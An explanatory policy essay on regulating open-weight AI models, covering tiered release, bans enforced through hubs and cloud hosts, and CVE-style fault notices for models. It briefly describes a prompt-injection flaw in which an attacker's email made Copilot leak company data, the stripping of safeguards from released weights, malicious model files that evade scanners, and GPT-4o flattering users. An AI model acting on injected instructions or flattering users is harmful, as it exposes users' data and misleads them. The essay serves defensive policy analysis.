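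The Trump administration has a voluntary safety review for new models. Little is public about it, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). The exclusion followed a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies.

The campaign responded to some administration officials who had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. MacCarthy explains that the officials wanted to retaliate for the alleged distillation of American companies' closed models. American startups and larger companies use the Chinese models widely, so restrictions would affect many operators. One possible restriction is a ban on using the models in federal contract work.

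Such a ban would apply to operators instead of developers and give contractors a strong reason to switch. But it would be based on a model's country of origin, so it would not help a contractor judge whether a particular version had a fault or whether a corrected version was safe. A contractor who replaced R1 with an old Llama model would satisfy the rule but could still be running a model that nobody was repairing. Contractors would also need time to comply, because companies can easily adapt open-weight models to specialised uses, and each adaptation adds work to any later switch.

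### The case for acting before release

*Beyond the Binary*, which Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 and posted to a research archive in February 2026, argues that the decision to publish a model's weights should depend on evidence that the model is safe enough. That decision is the last point at which the developer has full control. Afterwards, the developer cannot recall the weights, other people can remove the safeguards, and licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence forbade military use, for example, yet researchers in China allegedly used Llama for military purposes.

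They propose tiers of access in which most models could remain open to everyone. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, the developer would let only verified researchers download the weights, as some medical databases do with patients' records. Others could experiment with the model in a closed environment without getting a copy. Some models might be too dangerous for any form of open release. National AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and test methods.

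Each developer currently decides for itself which safety precautions to take. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that OpenAI tried to turn gpt-oss into a dangerous model before publishing it, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks but presented no comparable tests. A tiered system would achieve little if cautious developers followed it and a competitor published an equally capable model without restrictions.

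The proposal is aimed mainly at preventing misuse, but it could also make later repairs easier. If a developer verified everyone who downloaded the weights, it would have a list of people to warn about a fault. Hosting the model for a period before releasing the weights would also help expose faults that tests miss. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, became obvious within days of ordinary use, early enough for OpenAI to correct it on its own computers. The UK AI Security Institute likewise recommends releasing models in stages and monitoring each stage.

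Defenders of openness reply that outsiders find and repair faults that developers miss. Smaller cases offer good evidence for this. A volunteer corrected the settings that made Llama 3 keep generating text, and Microsoft's tests exposed a weakness in Perplexity's version of R1. Özcan and colleagues accept that independent researchers need to study and stress-test these models. Under their middle tier, verified researchers could still do this work, but an anonymous volunteer might not qualify. People in a closed environment might be able to report a fault but not test a repair to the weights.

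This burden seems acceptable for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but excessive for one whose worst fault is a missing stop signal. The two are hard to tell apart before release because tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects instead that controls on distribution work poorly when anyone can copy a file. That is a strong argument against relying on deletion, but a weaker one against withholding a model that nobody outside the company has copied yet. The paper also points out that a closed model can pose serious risks if outsiders cannot see how people use it. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 support that point.

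### Hubs and cloud companies as places to enforce a ban

MacCarthy thinks governments can still do much after a model is released. He wants the United States to review both open and closed models and ban those that fail. Critics object that copies spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all these companies. After a ban, a dangerous model would circulate in the same parts of the internet as stolen credit cards. Some people would still find it, but ordinary companies would not use it.

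Voluntary removals support part of this. Downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were far lower after Runway deleted it, although the model was also ageing. But when Civitai banned models of real people, users moved thousands of those models to another hub. Unlike a single company's decision, a legal ban could cover every large hub at once.

The effect of a ban on hosting also depends on the model's size. The full R1 is too large for most people's machines, so they use it through a hosting company, and a ban would affect nearly all of its users. But an image generator or a small Llama runs on a home computer, and one private copy is enough to keep it in use indefinitely. Compression makes a ban even less effective by letting larger models run on cheaper machines.

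MacCarthy admits that offshore companies are the real gap and calls for cooperation with China, which develops many of the leading open models. His comparison with closed models is less convincing. He notes that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or training another model on their output, but the developer of a hosted model can watch for such attempts and close the account, which an open-weight developer cannot do.

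European law currently requires little of hubs when a model is faulty. The Cyber Resilience Act requires commercial distributors to help correct, withdraw or recall products that they know have a serious fault, but hosting software in an open repository does not by itself make a hub a distributor. A government could extend a similar duty to hubs, limited to model versions that a regulator had named. It could also require hosting companies to switch to a corrected version if one exists, which would protect their customers without taking the model away.

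### Telling operators about a faulty model

Operators have to learn of a fault before they can act on it. For software, a company can use scanning tools to check its installed programs against CVE records.

The CVE system works normally for flaws in the programs that load and run AI models, and it has also covered attacks through a model's input. In 2025, for example, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw that allowed an attacker's email to make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

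Other faults are in the model files themselves. CMS reports that security researchers found about 100 models on a large hub that ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them. The hub's scanning partner reported about 350,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across the models it examined. Scanners can look for such code, but attackers have evaded them by using an unusual compression format.

No system of similar reach covers what a model says or does. If researchers find that one version of a model gives dangerous medical advice, they can write a paper, tell the developer or submit the case to a volunteer project such as the AI Vulnerability Database, but an operator's scanning tools will generally not report the problem. Under the AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models report serious incidents to the authorities, which does not in itself inform operators. The authorities can also find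 out late. 高 quotes a member of the European Parliament complaining that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

A useful notice for models would need to identify the exact files affected. A hash can identify an unmodified copy, but fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the hash and may leave the fault in place, so the notice would also need a record of which models descend from the faulty one. Hubs have part of this record, because many uploaders name the model they started from. The UK AI Security Institute notes that researchers are also developing ways to trace a model's ancestry from the model itself. It thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to adopt these methods.

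Companies would also need to know which models their products contain. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep an inventory of software components, and CMS expects that in practice this inventory will have to include AI models. The programs that run models could then deliver the warning, as llama.cpp did for badly converted copies of Llama 3. A program that regularly downloaded a list of known faults could warn users who never visited the model's page, but not those who worked entirely offline.

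Publishing a fault can also help people who want to exploit it. Software developers usually prepare a fix before they reveal the details, and the number of vulnerable copies falls as users install it. But someone planning a crime can read a notice about a jailbreak and choose to keep the old weights. A developer could reduce this risk by naming the faulty version publicly but giving the working prompts only to hosting companies and trusted testers. Operators would know to upgrade, and the hosting companies, which serve the most users, could check that the new version had fixed the fault.
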